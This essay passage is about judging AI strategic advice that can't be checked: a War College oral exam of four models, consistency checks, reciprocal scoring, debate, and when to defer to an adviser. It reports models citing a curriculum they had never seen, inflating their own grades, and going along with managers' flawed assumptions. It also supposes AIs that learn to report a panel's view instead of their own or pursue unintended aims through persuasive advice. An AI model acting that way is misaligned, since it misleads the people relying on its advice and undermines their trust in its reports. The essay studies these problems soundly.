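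Nobody knows the right answer for each of these companies, so we can't tell from the study how often the models were wrong. An adviser who always recommends long-term growth may be right for 60% of companies, the same success rate as the good adviser in earlier examples. But a board pays for advice about its own company, and would learn nothing about that company from this adviser.

Before any results are in, a firm can test whether an adviser takes a company's circumstances into account. It can ask the adviser about two companies that clearly need opposite advice, such as one with six months of cash left and one with enough for ten years. An adviser who tells both to put long-term growth first is wrong about at least one of them.

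### An oral exam at the Army War College

The US Army War College examines its senior officer students in a 90-minute conversation. In February and March 2026, faculty gave a version of this exam by voice to four AI models in a pilot called MilBench. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), three panels asked two or three questions from the official list, such as how the United States should confront the main threat from a region, and then asked follow-up questions of their own choosing. The panels graded the models on integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication.

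All four models passed. Claude averaged 3.98 on a scale where an A+ is 4.33, while ChatGPT and Grok averaged 3.38 and Gemini 3.28. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead is highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but their test treats every category grade as independent evidence. The grades came from only eight examiners, and an examiner who likes an answer tends to mark it up in all three categories. It is safer to compare the models panel by panel. Claude came first with all three panels, and if the four models were equally good, one of them would do that about 6% of the time.

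Claude also talked more than ChatGPT. Its first answers to one panel lasted nine or ten minutes, while ChatGPT's lasted about 30 seconds. One examiner gave Claude an A+ and doubted that any student would ever be so comprehensive. Another would have preferred it to state an opinion and defend it. Claude named John Nagl, one of the panelists, when asked for the main thinkers behind American counterinsurgency in Iraq.

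The follow-up questions exposed errors that might have gone unnoticed in a polished essay. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and cited a War College curriculum it had never seen. Gemini graded itself A, A and A−, while the faculty gave it B, B and B+.

Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students, but all eight knew they were grading AI. Boyce and colleagues suggest using anonymous transcripts next time. They also write that the exam measures strategic knowledge and doesn't reproduce the judgment that military intellect requires. For a human student, the exam counts for less than a tenth of the final grade and comes after superiors have watched that officer make decisions for many years, whereas an AI model that passes has no record beyond the exam.

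### Catching contradictions

A judge can sometimes tell that two answers contradict each other without knowing which is right. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to AI systems whose answers people can't easily check. They found that a superhuman chess program sometimes gave equivalent positions different values, and that some of GPT-4's forecasts showed sports records getting worse over time.

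Suppose the appliance maker's adviser recommends entering Brazil and puts the chance of success at 60%. To check this, the board asks what success depends on. The adviser says that entry will fail unless the currency holds its value (70% likely) and a large retailer then agrees to stock the products (60% likely if the currency holds). The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so success can't be more likely than that. This matters because entry is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 46.7%. In an afternoon, the board has learned that either the advice or one of the other figures is wrong.

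Paleka and colleagues later measured contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them. An adviser who gives the currency a 60% chance of falling and a 55% chance of not falling should be willing to pay €0.60 for a bet that pays €1 if it falls and €0.55 for a bet that pays €1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells the adviser both bets collects €1.15 and pays out €1 whatever happens. Forecasters with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, so the check gives some information about accuracy.

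Other checks change a detail that shouldn't affect the advice. A board could send the same figures twice, once saying that the chief executive loves the Brazilian plan and once saying that the chief executive hates it. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models on 30 management scenarios and found that some challenged a manager's flawed assumptions while others went along with them. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that sophisticated reasoning makes a model better at analysis but also more open to influences that aren't evidence.

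The adviser who recommends long-term growth to everyone would pass most of these tests easily, and so would one with a complete and consistent set of false beliefs about Brazilian retailers. Dai and colleagues summarise recent benchmarks as showing that leading models write coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt them or respond to competitors. Developers can also train a model to avoid contradictions, and the easiest way to do that may be to make its errors consistent with each other.

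### Predicting what a skilled panel would say

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, a method for questions whose answers will never be known. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to predicting the median answer of another skilled group. The appliance maker could separately ask ten experienced strategists what profit they would expect from entering Brazil and from staying at home, then score the adviser's predictions of the two medians. If the strategists are good and are trying to be right, the adviser can usually predict their medians best by estimating the profits as accurately as possible.

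Unlike a forecasting record, this method can be used to grade forecasts about the option the firm turns down. In one of Karger and colleagues' studies, on questions whose answers later became known, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people rewarded for being right. In another, they used it to estimate how many lives various Covid-19 policies would save, which nobody could ever check directly.

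Scoring forecasts by their squared distance from a panel's median estimate penalizes an adviser who knows more than the panel. Suppose the panel's median estimate of the chance of success is 50%, and the adviser has excellent reasons to believe it is 65%. Reporting 65% gives the adviser a squared error of 0.0225, while reporting 50% gives an error of zero. An AI trained on such scores would learn to make the same judgments as the panel, or at least to report them.

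### Leaving the grade to a later judge

A better judge of strategic advice may exist in ten years. Gooen has suggested recording an AI's recommended strategy now and having the most trusted AI evaluator of the 2030s grade it on a numerical scale. Forecasters would predict that grade today, so the client wouldn't have to wait for it. If they expected "enter Brazil" to receive 80 out of 100 and "stay at home" to receive 55, the client's board could use those forecasts to decide this week.

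The idea is attractive because the later judge can grade both options and may understand strategy better than anyone alive now. But its training text will probably include what happened in Brazil, and much of that text will come from people writing with hindsight. Hiding the result from it is as difficult as hiding the past from a model in a historical replay. There will still be no record of the counterfactual, though ten more years of other firms' market entries might help the judge estimate it better.

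Forecasters have to predict the evaluator's tastes as well as the merits of the advice. If they expect the evaluator of 2036 to favor caution, they will give cautious advice a high forecast today. Someone in 2036 will also have to decide whether to trust that evaluator on strategy, using much the same kinds of evidence that boards have now.

### Explanations and debate

A judge may see the point of a good idea, such as Van Riper's motorcycle messengers, once someone explains it. But explanations also persuade people of false claims. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, while users without expertise have few ways to check it. In experiments Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

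Strategic advice can be valuable because people believe it, even when it is wrong, which makes the problem worse. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models a company that gains when each decision suits the market and also when its decisions suit each other. Suppose the factory manager and the marketing manager can each choose cheap or luxury goods. Each choice that suits the Brazilian market, which wants cheap goods, adds €10 million, and two matching choices add a further €15 million. An adviser who wrongly recommends luxury goods but convinces both managers adds €15 million, more than the €10 million added by one who rightly recommends cheap goods but convinces only the factory manager. If both managers had believed the right advice, it would have added €35 million.

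Gans concludes that an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, because managers will tend to agree with it anyway. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and assumes that AI works well when data is plentiful but is hard to believe on matters of judgment. If the assumption is right, advice that goes beyond what managers already believe will often fail unless someone orders managers to follow it, and a careful board would want strong evidence before giving that order.

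Debate is meant to make persuasion help the judge. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, so each helps its own case by exposing the other's mistakes. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, with people as debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

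These gains are large, but the debaters could quote the story, which can settle much of a dispute. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again beat a single adviser assigned at random to the right or wrong side. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when they had no such text.

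A debate about Brazil would contain both kinds of argument. If one model claims that import duties would eliminate the profit, the other can produce the tariff schedule. But if it claims that the main local rival will give up within a year, the other has no source to quote, and the board must again decide which model sounds right. Debate should therefore be good at removing factual errors from strategic advice, but nobody has yet shown that it helps judges assess claims that can't be checked against a source.

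### When to defer to an adviser

Some AI safety researchers have considered this problem because they expect to hand over much of their own work to AI, including decisions about how to handle more powerful AI. In a 2025 essay on automating safety research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a system's output from evaluating the process that produced it. Conceptual work, like strategic advice, can't be settled by experiment or proof, so he expects it to be the hardest kind to evaluate by its output.

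In the same year, Josh Clymer asked when developers could safely "pass the buck" to AI. The systems would have to be both trustworthy and capable enough for the work. A human consultant may favour a plan that leads to more consulting, and an AI might have aims that its developer never intended. Advice that served those aims could still be coherent and persuasive. Researchers can look for such aims by testing how a model behaves when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is checking, or by examining its internal workings. Good results would make it more likely that the adviser is honest, but its advice could still be wrong.

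Whether a firm defers to its AI adviser matters only when the AI and the firm's experts disagree. Suppose the experts answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right 79% of the time, so the firm should follow it. If the AI answers only half of all questions correctly, it is right in 30% of disagreements, and the firm should ignore it. On any one question, the board may be unable to tell which case it is in, because in both it sees the AI recommending something the experts consider a mistake.

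Professional Go players faced this problem during AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move looked so strange that commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo itself estimated that a human would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. They could change their minds because the game ended that afternoon and they could replay the position. If an AI gave the appliance maker advice as strange and as good as that move, the panel would give it a low grade, just as it would a bad idea, and the firm would probably stay in its home market.
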